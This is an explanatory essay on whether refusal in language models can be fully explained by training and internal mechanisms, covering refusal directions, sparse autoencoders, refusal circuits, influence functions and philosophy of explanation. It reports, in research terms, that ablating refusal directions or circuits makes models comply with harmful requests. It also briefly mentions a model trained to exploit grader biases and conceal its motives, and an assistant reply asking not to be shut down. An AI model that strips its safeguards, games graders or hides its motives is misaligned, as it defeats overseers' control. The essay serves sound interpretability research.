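# Whether refusal in language models can be fully explained by their internal mechanisms

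## Refusal, and what can be observed inside a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that turn these models into chat assistants also train them to decline some requests. A model refuses when it declines a request because the request is harmful or because the model lacks the ability or information needed to fulfill it. Most research on refusal concerns harmful requests.

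In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-3 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, for a defamatory article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin. The model gave a typical refusal, answering "I cannot create content that defames a U.S. president or any individual" and offering to help with something else.

One explanation for the refusal is that Meta trained the model to refuse. This is a *training explanation*, which cites the training that produced the refusal. Another is that certain internal patterns became active while the model processed the request and made a reply beginning with "I cannot" more likely. This is a *mechanistic explanation*, which cites the parts of the model at work during the response and how they interact. The two are compatible, but nobody seriously doubts the first, while the second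 is a hypothesis that some good experiments support but that still has large gaps. Can someone know that a model refuses because of its training and still have only a hypothesis about how? Many things inside the model also have a small effect on whether it refuses, and nobody has interpreted most of them. Do they put a full explanation out of reach?

### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. A transformer first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then looks up a vector for each token, which in Llama-3 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

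Llama-3 8B has 32 layers, and each has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions: at the last token of the request, it can bring in information from the positions of "defamatory" and "president". The MLP part ("multi-layer perceptron") works on each position separately, using thousands of simple units called neurons. In the plainest design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a multiple of its own fixed vector back in. For the stream $x_i$ at position $i$, one layer computes

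$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \text{Attn}(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \text{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i).$$

In these formulas, each part only adds to the stream, although a part can cancel earlier material by adding its negative. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

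After the last layer, the model compares the final stream with a vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in its vocabulary. The result is a score, or *logit*, for that token as the next one. Leaving aside a rescaling step, and writing $e$ for the original token vector and $a_l$ and $m_l$ for what attention and MLP added in layer $l$,

$$\text{logit}(t) = u_t \cdot e + \sum_l \left(u_t \cdot a_l + u_t \cdot m_l\right).$$

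So the score for "cannot" is the exact sum of contributions from each part of each layer. Explaining the score also requires tracing how the parts affect one another, because what layer 20 adds depends on what layers 1 to 19 have already added. A part with no direct effect on the score can still affect it strongly through later parts that use its output.

A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the whole computation again for the next one, so a refusal of twenty words takes twenty or more passes. Once "I cannot" is part of the text, most of the likely continuations are refusals, so the point just before the reply begins is a natural place to study refusal. Chat models have a few fixed marker tokens between the user's request and the reply, and Arditi and colleagues concentrated their analysis on those positions.

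### How training produces a model that refuses

Before training, the model's *weights*, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what each layer does, are random. In pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text, and at each token an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The model becomes good at predicting text, but it is not yet an assistant. Given the request for a defamatory article, it might write the article or continue with more requests, as if completing a list. It might also refuse, since its training text contains people refusing things, but nothing in pretraining makes it refuse reliably.

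Developers then train the model further, on much less text, to follow instructions and to decline harmful ones. In one method, they write or collect requests with the replies they want and use the same weight-shifting procedure to make those replies more probable. In another, people or other models compare two replies to one request, and training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. For the heroin article, the preferred reply is a refusal. Arditi and colleagues studied thirteen open chat models and classified the Qwen and Yi families as aligned by fine-tuning, the first method, and the Gemma and Llama families as aligned by preference optimization, the second.

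Developers do not choose which neurons produce refusals in either method. They supply examples and a way of scoring replies, and the algorithm changes whichever weights improve the score. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes this work as developing methods, environments and datasets to train its Claude models to be helpful, harmless and honest. All three are inputs to training, not parts of the network. According to the 2025 review *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, developers need only design the training process, and they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

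### Directions, features and superposition

Researchers who look for those mechanisms start from *activations*, the numbers a model computes while processing a text. One example is the 4,096 numbers in Llama's residual stream just before it wrote "I cannot". Activations change with the input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training.

A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a *direction* in that space can be used to reduce the list to one number. In two dimensions, with the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the activation $(5, 0)$, multiplying entry by entry and adding the results gives $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 0 = 3$, which is how far the activation extends along that direction. If this number tends to be high for requests a model refuses and low for those it answers, the direction may be related to refusal. Researchers have found directions like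 this for which changing the number also changes whether the model refuses, and they call them refusal directions.

A *feature* is an internal pattern of activity that researchers can label with a concept. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), for example, describes "harm detection" and "refusal" features in the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. People or other models assign the labels by looking at the texts on which a pattern is active and judging what those texts have in common. Researchers acknowledge that the definition is loose. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares features to the cells of an organism, but adds that cells are well defined while the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

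Neurons in language models are typically *polysemantic*, meaning that each is active for several unrelated things. A neuron that is active on requests about poisons might also be active on baseball scores, so its activity alone would be weak evidence of why the model refused.

The leading explanation for this is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that very small networks can do this. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, it stored more than two, with some interference between them.

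*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a still smaller example that shows why rarity matters. It stores two yes-or-no features in a single number by subtracting the second from the first. If the first is "the request mentions a weapon" and the second is "the request is in Welsh", then $+1$ means only a weapon, $-1$ means only Welsh and $0$ means neither. The scheme fails only when a request in Welsh mentions a weapon, because the two features cancel and the number is $0$. If each feature occurs once in a hundred requests, independently of the other, that happens once in ten thousand. A simple nonlinear readout then recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature, while no linear readout can recover more than half. A researcher who tried only linear readouts could wrongly conclude that the information was not there.

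How far this carries over to large language models is less certain than its popularity might suggest. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what to generalize from their toy networks to real ones. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, don't settle the question either, because they can occur even when the features' directions don't overlap. Shi and colleagues describe two features on perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neurons, so that every neuron responds to both. They therefore define superposition by the directions and by whether a decoder can still recover the features, not by neurons.

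### Sparse autoencoders, ablation and steering

If features do lie in overlapping directions, researchers need some way of pulling them apart. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features out of many. It approximates an activation $h$ as

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a learned direction, and almost all of the strengths $f_i$ are zero on any one text. For the moment before Llama's refusal, it might return a few dozen active features, some with labels such as "defamation" or "public official" and others that nobody can make sense of. The full list can run to millions. That is too many for people to label by hand, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents a pipeline in which language models write the labels. The list can also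 have unpredictable gaps, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note, so the absence of a "refusal" feature from it is weak evidence that the model has none.

A feature's label describes what the feature correlates with, but the feature may have no effect. Researchers test for an effect by intervening. *Ablation* removes a part or direction from the computation. If the model stops declining the heroin article when one feature is removed, that feature contributed to the refusal. *Steering* adds a direction to the activations. If the model then declines to give a recipe for bread, that direction can cause refusal, at least at the strength the researchers used.

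Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on six levels, which helps in judging what such experiments establish. The lowest-level claim is that the activations contain some readable information about the feature. Successful ablation or steering supports the fifth level, that the feature changes behavior through the intended pathway. The sixth is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model really computes. Their test for faithfulness is whether the explanation predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to, both inside the model and in its output. A single successful ablation is far from enough to show this. Lindsey and colleagues draw attribution graphs, which show how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt, and they likewise treat these graphs as hypotheses to test with interventions.

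### Unrecorded and uninterpreted

Anyone who has a model's weights can observe the parts of it that remain unexplained. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, compares this with studying a living brain in the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*. A neuroscientist can record only some neurons, with noise, on a limited number of stimuli. A researcher studying an artificial network can record every neuron without noise, on as many inputs as they like, and can go back to exactly the same neurons for anything they missed.

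A complete recording of a refusal that has already happened takes little storage. Llama-3 8B has 32 MLP layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 neurons. The residual stream adds 131,072 numbers across those layers, which brings the total to about 590,000 numbers per token before counting attention. At two bytes each, that is a little over a megabyte per token. Someone still has to run the prompt, and nobody can run every possible prompt.

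The recording doesn't show what the activations mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that activations carry rich information, but "as lists of raw numbers, they are opaque to a human reader". Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program, which is fully available but has to be reverse engineered before a person can follow it. Even with good features, the weights would be hard to interpret. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that features have to interact through a residual stream with fewer dimensions than there are features. Two features that never occur together can therefore have a strong connection in the weights that plays no useful part in the model's behavior, and a reader could mistake that connection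 for part of the mechanism.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to get around the problem by training one copy of Claude to describe an activation in English and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that they used this indirect method because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly. The rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the originals, but the descriptions sometimes contained false claims about the text the model was reading.

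When people say that most of what happens during a refusal is unobserved, they mostly mean that it is uninterpreted. For example, a sparse autoencoder's error is the difference between two known vectors, so a researcher can print it to the computer's full precision. The error belongs to the *remainder*, the part of the computation that a given explanation leaves uninterpreted, and more recording would not shrink it.

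Outsiders usually cannot record the activations behind a proprietary model's refusals. Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the weights of Claude or of their main GPT models, so most people can see only the input and output text. Staff have more access. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes monitoring methods at Anthropic that inspect a model's activations directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed outside evaluators, with access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. That would help a few organizations. Everyone else has to rely on what Anthropic publishes about Claude's refusals, though they can rerun the experiments on Llama's.

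## Knowing that training caused refusal without knowing how

People can check a training explanation without reading the model's activations. Someone who says that Llama refused to write the heroin article because Meta trained it to is claiming that an algorithm earlier changed the model's weights using examples or scores that favored refusals, and that without those changes the model would have been less likely to refuse.

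The claim that training caused a refusal could be false. Companies often put hidden instructions ahead of the user's message, or run a separate filter that replaces the model's reply with a stock one, and a refusal can come from either. Someone who downloads Llama and runs it without instructions or a filter can rule both out, which leaves the request and the weights as possible causes. Since the weights began as random numbers, all coherent output depends partly on training, so the claim is close to trivial if "training" means all of it. People usually mean that the model would not have refused without the later training aimed at declining harmful requests.

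### Records, comparisons and retraining

Developers' records are the most direct evidence of what the training contained. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic state that safety fine-tuning trains the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model to refuse harmful requests, and that fine-tuning also taught it to begin refusals with "I apologize". They therefore chose the word "I" as the starting point for tracing a refusal backward. Such records show what a company tried to do, but training can fail or have unintended effects.

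*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three *base models*, which have had only pretraining, and the chat models that developers had made from them. Each model received 100 harmful instructions, and replies that opened with phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" counted as refusals. On average the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models 90%, while both refused about 3% of harmless ones. Chat training raised refusal of harmful requests in particular, but it also teaches a model to follow instructions and to write in a certain tone, and this comparison can't separate those effects.

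Retraining gets closer to a controlled experiment. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3 8B on examples of refusals. The model complied with 50% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, before this training and 17% after. Its refusal rate for harmless requests that merely look dangerous rose from 0.8% to 18.8%. The starting weights were the same, so the extra training is the obvious cause of both changes.

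None of this evidence depends on knowing what happens inside the model. Medicine has many similar cases. James Lind's 1747 trial on sailors gave good reason to think that citrus fruit cures scurvy, but chemists didn't isolate vitamin C until around 1930. Lind had to rule out other explanations for the sailors' recovery, such as rest or the other remedies. To learn how citrus worked, chemists had to rule out other substances in the fruit. Researchers can show that a remedy works before they start studying how, and they can similarly show that training caused refusal without knowing how it did so.

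### Many mechanisms fit the same training

Training scores what the model writes, and different internal mechanisms can write the same thing. When developers fine-tune a model on example replies, the algorithm tries to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for a request and $y$ for the reply the developers want. The weights enter this formula only through the probabilities they give to the replies. One setting might compute a single "this is harmful" value halfway through the network and base every refusal on it. Another might have separate detectors for defamation, poisons and hacking, each of which raises the score of "I cannot" without the others. If both give the example replies the same probabilities, they have the same loss, and nothing in the training data favors one over the other. The algorithm itself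 may favor one, because it starts from particular weights and moves in small steps, but nobody can yet predict from this which mechanism it will reach.

Another experiment by Yu and colleagues comes close to showing this in practice. They trained Qwen-2.5 7B three times on the same set of preferences between safe and harmful replies, and varied which weights the algorithm could change. In the first run, it could change weights throughout the model. In the second, it could change only a random selection of under 1% of the units in the MLP layers, and in the third, only an equally small set that they had picked out as important for refusal. Compliance with HarmBench requests fell from 34% to zero in all three runs. But on harmless requests that look dangerous, the first model refused 35% of the time, the second 8% and the third 18%.

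The three runs passed the same refusal test, though each changed the model in different places. Those changes could all feed one mechanism further along, so they don't prove that there are three mechanisms. Training randomly selected units also doesn't work in every model. In Mistral 7B, it barely reduced compliance, from 39.6% to 37.7%. Still, someone who knew only the training data and the HarmBench score could not have told the three Qwen models apart.

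What researchers can offer about the inside of such a model is therefore a mechanism sketch, with some steps only named or guessed.

### Causes in the past and causes at work now

Biologists have long dealt with questions that have one answer in an animal's history and another in its body. In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler in New Hampshire began to fly south on the night of August 25. The warbler eats insects and would starve there in winter, and its species had evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right cues. Mayr called these *ultimate* causes. The days had also grown short enough to make the bird ready to leave, and a cold air mass had just arrived. Mayr called these *proximate* causes. He thought biology needs both kinds of explanation and that they don't compete.

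The proximate causes of the model's refusal to write the heroin article are the text of the request and the activations it produced. Meta's training is an ultimate cause, as are whatever reasons Meta had for not wanting its model to defame people. The training explanation and the mechanistic one are therefore compatible, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

Mayr's division has only two sides, and training sits awkwardly in it. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen offered a finer one in *On aims and methods of Ethology* (1963), where he listed four questions about any behavior:

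- **Causation** asks what produces the behavior at the moment. For the refusal, the answer would be a mechanistic explanation.
- **Survival value** asks what the behavior does that helps it persist. Refusing replies got better scores in training, and a company has commercial and legal reasons to keep a model that produces them.
- **Ontogeny** asks how the behavior developed in the individual. The answer would describe how Llama's weights changed from random numbers through pretraining and fine-tuning.
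- **Evolution** asks how it arose over generations. Chat models have ancestors too, in the sense that developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote.

Lindsey and colleagues compare training to evolution because both are simple processes that produce intricate mechanisms. In Tinbergen's terms, though, training one network is mostly ontogeny. The algorithm changes a single set of weights step by step, which is more like an animal learning than a species evolving.

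The philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes, from *Explaining Behavior* (1988), fits refusal best. When a room cools and a thermostat turns on the furnace, the drop in temperature is the *triggering cause*. The *structuring cause* is whatever set up the thermostat to respond that way, such as an electrician's wiring. The request for a defamatory article triggered Llama's refusal, and training is the structuring cause because it explains why such a request leads to "I cannot" rather than an article.

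Dretske argued that learning can give an internal state control over behavior because of what the state indicates. If fine-tuning gave some pattern in Llama control over "I cannot" because the pattern occurs on harmful requests, then the pattern now causes refusals partly because it indicates harm. That would be a substantial link between the training explanation and the mechanistic one, but only if such a pattern exists, and training records alone can't establish that it does.

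### Does training explain this refusal, or only the tendency?

One might object that Meta's training explains why Llama tends to refuse, but not why it refused this request. The philosopher Elliott Sober made a well-known argument of this form about natural selection in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). He imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why any particular child can. One has to look at the child's own lessons to explain that.

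Fine-tuning is more like the lessons than the admission rule, because it changed the weights that later produced the refusal. The training explanation therefore applies to the individual network. The admission rule would be the better comparison if Meta had made fifty models at random and released the one that refused most.

It is harder to say whether training explains an individual reply. Chat programs usually pick each token partly at random, according to the model's probabilities. If a model would refuse a request in nine attempts out of ten, training can explain that probability but not why this particular attempt produced a refusal. Researchers can remove this randomness by always taking the most likely token, as Kissane and colleagues did. They can then give the same request to the model before and after fine-tuning and see whether this particular refusal appears only afterward.

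A second gap is how the training generalized. Meta's fine-tuning data probably didn't contain a request for an article about a president's heroin addiction. If so, the refusal depends on something the model learned from other requests and applied to this one. A person who cites the training is assuming that this happened. That is an assumption about the mechanism, though not a detailed one, and the before-and-after comparison can support it.

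Saying that a model was "trained *to*" refuse also implies that someone intended the refusal, which "because of training" does not. When fine-tuned Llama refuses a harmless request because it contains an alarming word, training caused the refusal, but nobody was trying to train that behavior. Yu and colleagues' model refused 18.8% of harmless requests, mostly in cases like this.

### Base models that already refuse

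Refusal can develop before fine-tuning. Kissane and colleagues found a 48% refusal rate in base models. Until 2024 it was natural to assume that the relevant training was fine-tuning, and Arditi and colleagues, for example, had described refusal as developing only at that stage.

Their numbers also limit how many refusals can be attributed to chat training. At the average rates, the chat model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and the base model refuses 48. If the chat model refuses all 48 of those, its other 42 refusals are new. At most 52 can be new, because the base model did not refuse 52 requests. So between 47% and 58% of the requests the chat model refuses are ones the base model would not have refused. The exact figures deserve little weight, because small changes to the prompt can change a base model's refusal rate a lot.

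For two of the models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the researchers also found evidence that the refusal mechanism existed before fine-tuning. Adding a refusal direction from the chat model to the base model's activations made the base model refuse more, and removing the direction made it almost stop refusing. They concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had built.

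A model that only predicts text may refuse requests because its training text contained ChatGPT's refusals, which have been all over the web since late 2022. If so, Qwen refuses partly because OpenAI trained a different model to refuse, which literally answers Tinbergen's question about ancestry. Other researchers who commented on the post pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data and that Qwen's developers have used their models to write pretraining data, so these "base" models had already had some of the treatment that people associate with fine-tuning.

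To avoid the problem, Kissane and colleagues also tested LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while those of Vicuna, the chat model made from it, were long and moralizing. The direction from the base model often produced what they call an "incompetent refusal", in which the model claims it doesn't understand or can't help. Removing a refusal direction stopped Vicuna from refusing but not LLaMA 1. Fine-tuning seems to have added something new here, although LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, which could explain some of the difference.

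Perhaps a base model refuses because it is continuing a conversation with an assistant, and assistants in ordinary text sometimes decline requests. A follow-up test in the discussion of the post fits this explanation. Pythia 12B, an older model with public training data, refused 13% of harmful requests under a plain prompt and 100% under one describing a helpful and polite assistant, though many of those refusals were of the incompetent kind.

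### SafeEvo and the search for a circuit

Yu and colleagues looked for the parts of base models that produce these early refusals. They left the weights unchanged, gave every unit in the MLP layers an on/off switch, and optimized the switches to find a small set of units that would produce refusals by itself and whose removal would make the rest of the model comply. They call such a set a refusal circuit.

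In base versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, it found circuits containing less than 1% of the MLP units. With all other MLP units turned off, the models refused every harmful request in a collection that was not used in the search. The intact models refused 48%, 35% and 16% of these requests, respectively. Removing the circuits instead almost eliminated refusals and raised compliance on HarmBench from 33–48% to 88–91%. Removing the same number of random units had a much smaller effect.

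The removal result is good evidence that these units matter to refusal in base models. The 100% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the collection contained only harmful requests and a set of units that refused everything would also score 100%. The Mistral circuit refuses every request, while the intact model refuses only 16%, so the two behave differently on most of the collection. An optimizer with about a million switches may be able to assemble a refusing network from parts that the model never uses together in that way.

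When the researchers repeated the search on one model from scratch, the circuits had an average overlap of only 0.26, measured as the number of units two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. At that overlap, two circuits of equal size share about 41% of their units. Chance would give less than 1%, but the overlap is still much too low to call any one circuit the refusal circuit.

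This variation also affects their account of how circuits change during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama to refuse, saved copies along the way, and started each search from the circuit found in the previous copy. The overlap between neighboring copies fell gradually from 0.98 to 0.78, and the base model's circuit overlapped by about 0.60 with later ones. They interpret this as gradual drift in the mechanism. That may be right, but if repeated searches on an unchanged model can find circuits that overlap by only 0.26, some of the apparent drift could come from the search.

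### Does fine-tuning connect what pretraining has learned?

Lindsey and colleagues proposed that a model learns about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then links these together so that they activate general "harmful request" features, which lead to a refusal.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports two pieces of evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first comes from estimates of how strongly the model's features connect across prompts. One group of features is active on particular dangers, such as backdoors in hacking, and mostly on ordinary text of the kind used in pretraining. These features feed into another group that is active on many kinds of harmful request, typically in a conversation between a person and an assistant. The second piece of evidence is that very few of the features extracted using pretraining text alone had to do with refusal.

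The hypothesis is plausible, but this evidence for it is indirect. The connections come from the finished model, so they don't show which ones formed last. Pretraining text contains few conversations in which an assistant refuses, so a method applied only to such text might miss refusal features even if they were already in the model. A comparison with Claude's base model would be a stronger test.

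The results on open models suggest that the hypothesis is about half right. If Gemma's base model already turns harmful requests into refusals along the same direction as the chat model, part of the mechanism existed before fine-tuning, which then strengthened it. LLaMA 1 fits the hypothesis better. How much of the mechanism fine-tuning has to build may depend on how many refusals and tidy assistant conversations the pretraining data contained.

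Newer work on individual neurons suggests the same thing. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. The models they studied had learned particular faults, such as hidden triggers for bad behavior, so the result applies to refusal only by analogy.

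That analogy may not hold. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow topic shifts a model's activations so strongly that the shift reveals the topic. They suspect overfitting, because the traces largely disappeared when they mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. They warn that narrowly trained models may be a poor guide to broad training, such as chat training, and refusal normally comes from broad training.

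Researchers can also separate the effects of the stages within later training. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had gone through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example replies. These versions gave unsafe answers and refused harmless requests at similar rates to the released models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The team doesn't extend this finding to other model families. They had expected a different result, which shows that even people with full training records can be wrong about which part of the training mattered.

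### Tracing a refusal to training examples

A training explanation can be more specific than "fine-tuning did it". *Training data attribution* tries to identify the examples that a given output depends on. The obvious method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do this for millions of examples. *Influence functions*, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to neural networks in 2017, estimate the answer without retraining. For a refusal $r$ to a request $x$, the influence of a training example $z$ is

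$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r \mid x)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \theta).$$

The first factor describes how changes in the weights affect the probability of the refusal, and the last describes how training on $z$ pushes the weights. $H$ measures how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction, and its inverse converts the push from $z$ into an estimate of how far the weights would move. If $I(z)$ is positive, counting $z$ more heavily in training would have made the refusal more likely.

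For a model with 8 billion weights, $H$ would have 64 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) did so for models of up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. One of their test cases was a reply in which an AI assistant asks not to be shut down. For a small model, the most influential texts shared phrases with the reply, while for the largest they shared themes, such as the wish to survive. For the heroin article, the method might show whether the refusal depends more on examples about defamation, examples about drugs, or refusals of every kind.

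The formula describes the effect of a small change to one example, but refusal probably depends on thousands of interchangeable examples. Suppose fine-tuning includes 10,000 refusals and any 500 would be enough to teach the model to refuse. Removing one then changes almost nothing, so someone who looked only at single removals would conclude that no example caused the behavior.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) reports a similar case for another trait, Gemini's habit of sometimes doubting that the year is really 2026. Gemini 3 Flash acquired this habit when the team fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts with replies from a stronger Gemini model. In 734 of the prompts, at least one of the available replies mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's replies to those prompts with replies from other models removed the habit. Deleting those prompts instead had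 almost no effect, so something in the remaining data was enough to produce the habit. The team could not tell what it was.

An example's effect also depends on the rest of the training set. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, showed in small models that the same examples can do very little in one training set and have a marked effect in another. So one refusal in the training data may have no fixed effect. Even a perfect attribution would not explain the mechanism, because it would link training examples to a reply without describing what happens in between.

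### When the model gives the explanation itself

When asked why it refused, a chat model often answers that its developers trained it to avoid harmful content. This is usually true, but it is unclear whether the model is introspecting or repeating what it has read.

A model can hardly learn by introspection that training caused its refusal. Training changed its weights without leaving it a memory of the changes. At most, the model could detect something currently active in it, such as a pattern that marks the request as harmful. In Dretske's terms, it might have access to what the request triggered, but not to the structuring cause, which is in the past. It can know about that cause only from what others say or by inference, as people know about their own infancy. Its training text contains many statements that companies train chatbots to refuse, and developers may add such statements on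 purpose.

Gemini's false doubts about the date came largely from the replies it learned to imitate, which shows how easily a model can pick up statements about its own situation. Training can also keep a model from disclosing why it behaves as it does. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in an automated grader and penalized for mentioning those biases. When asked, the model did not disclose its motives, although features related to the biases were active and affected its replies.

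A model's reports about its current processing can also be wrong. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to work out the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and its attribution graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

Other work suggests that models' self-reports are sometimes more than repetition. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices, using examples that never described the choices as risky. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking. They couldn't have copied that description from the fine-tuning data, but the same internal change might affect both the choices and the self-description. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) inserted the activation pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus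 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. By contrast, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) found that models' answers about grammar predicted their own internal probabilities no better than they predicted those of very similar models.

None of these experiments concerned refusal, but a version of Lindsey's could. A researcher could steer a model along a refusal direction until it refused to give a bread recipe, then ask it why. If it answered that its training tells it to avoid harmful content, it would be repeating a standard explanation that is false in this case. If it reported that something had pushed it to refuse a harmless request, but only while being steered, that would be some evidence of introspection.

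## What a full explanation of refusal would have to be

People who ask whether anyone can fully explain a refusal may want any of four things:

- a list of every *contributor*, meaning everything inside the model whose value makes some difference to whether it refuses
- a way to predict, for any input, whether the model will refuse
- everything that makes a difference to a stated contrast, such as why the model refused this request and answered that one
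- an account that a person can understand from beginning to end

Llama's refusal to write the heroin article shows that an explanation can meet some of these standards and fail others. Suppose someone offers the file of Llama's weights and the text of the request as the explanation. Anyone who runs the model on that text can print every activation, so no contributor is missing. Running it on other requests shows what it will do with them, and if the program always picks the most likely token, the prediction is never wrong. But a person who read one weight per second would need about 250 years to finish the file, and would know no more about refusal at the end. The weights and the request also contain the information needed to answer why Llama did one thing rather than another, but a reader would still have to find it.

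An explanation can also be easy to follow but incomplete. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of activity that appears on the heroin request but not on a request for a factual article about the same president, and that switching the pattern off or on reverses the model's response to each. This explains one contrast briefly, in a way anybody can follow. But it leaves out nearly everything that contributes to the response, and it doesn't predict how the model will respond to a question in Welsh about nerve gas.

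In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) borrow three levels from the vision scientist David Marr: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. They treat the field as peculiar because researchers have the whole implementation but lack the algorithm.

### Which fact about the refusal?

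A request to explain "this refusal" completely is unclear, because it leaves open which facts about the refusal need explaining. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965), used the example of the eruption of Vesuvius in 79 AD. Explaining every aspect of it would mean accounting for the temperature of the lava at every point, the fate of every victim, and the fact that some of the remains are now in a museum in Naples. The list has no end, so nobody could even describe the event completely. Hempel concluded that people can only sensibly ask for explanations of facts that a sentence can state, such as that the eruption lasted a certain number of hours. "Llama refused the request" and "Llama's reply began with 'I cannot'" both state facts of this kind, and they may need different explanations.

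Hempel held that an explanation is an argument whose premises, general laws and particular circumstances, entail the fact to be explained or make it highly probable. An account of refusal would therefore need a general rule connecting some condition of the model to refusing, plus evidence that the condition held. Hempel called an explanation *partial* when its premises support only something weaker than the stated fact. For example, Freud once wrote "October 20th" in his September notes and explained the slip by his wish that a patient due on that date were already there. Even if Freud's theory is true, it implies only that he would make some slip expressing the wish, not this particular one. Similarly, showing that a harm-related pattern makes Llama refuse may explain why it refused, but not why it wrote "I cannot create content that defames a U.S. president" rather than another refusal.

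Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, built the choice of fact into the question itself. On his account, a why-question has a topic, a set of alternatives that didn't happen, and a standard for what counts as relevant. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* calls the alternatives *foils*. As *Explanation's Many Contrasts* puts it, roughly, an explanation shows what picked out the actual fact from among the possibilities. "Because he was hungry" may explain why Adam ate the apple when the alternative is that he left it alone, but it won't explain why he chose the apple over a pear. The heroin refusal has at least four foils that researchers care about:

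| Llama refused the heroin request rather than... | What an answer has to cite |
|---|---|
| writing the article, as its base model might have | what later training changed in the weights |
| refusing nothing, as when asked for a factual article on the president | what differs in the activations on the two requests |
| refusing with "I'm sorry" | what favored one opening over another |
| misunderstanding the request and writing about something else | how it worked out what the user wanted |

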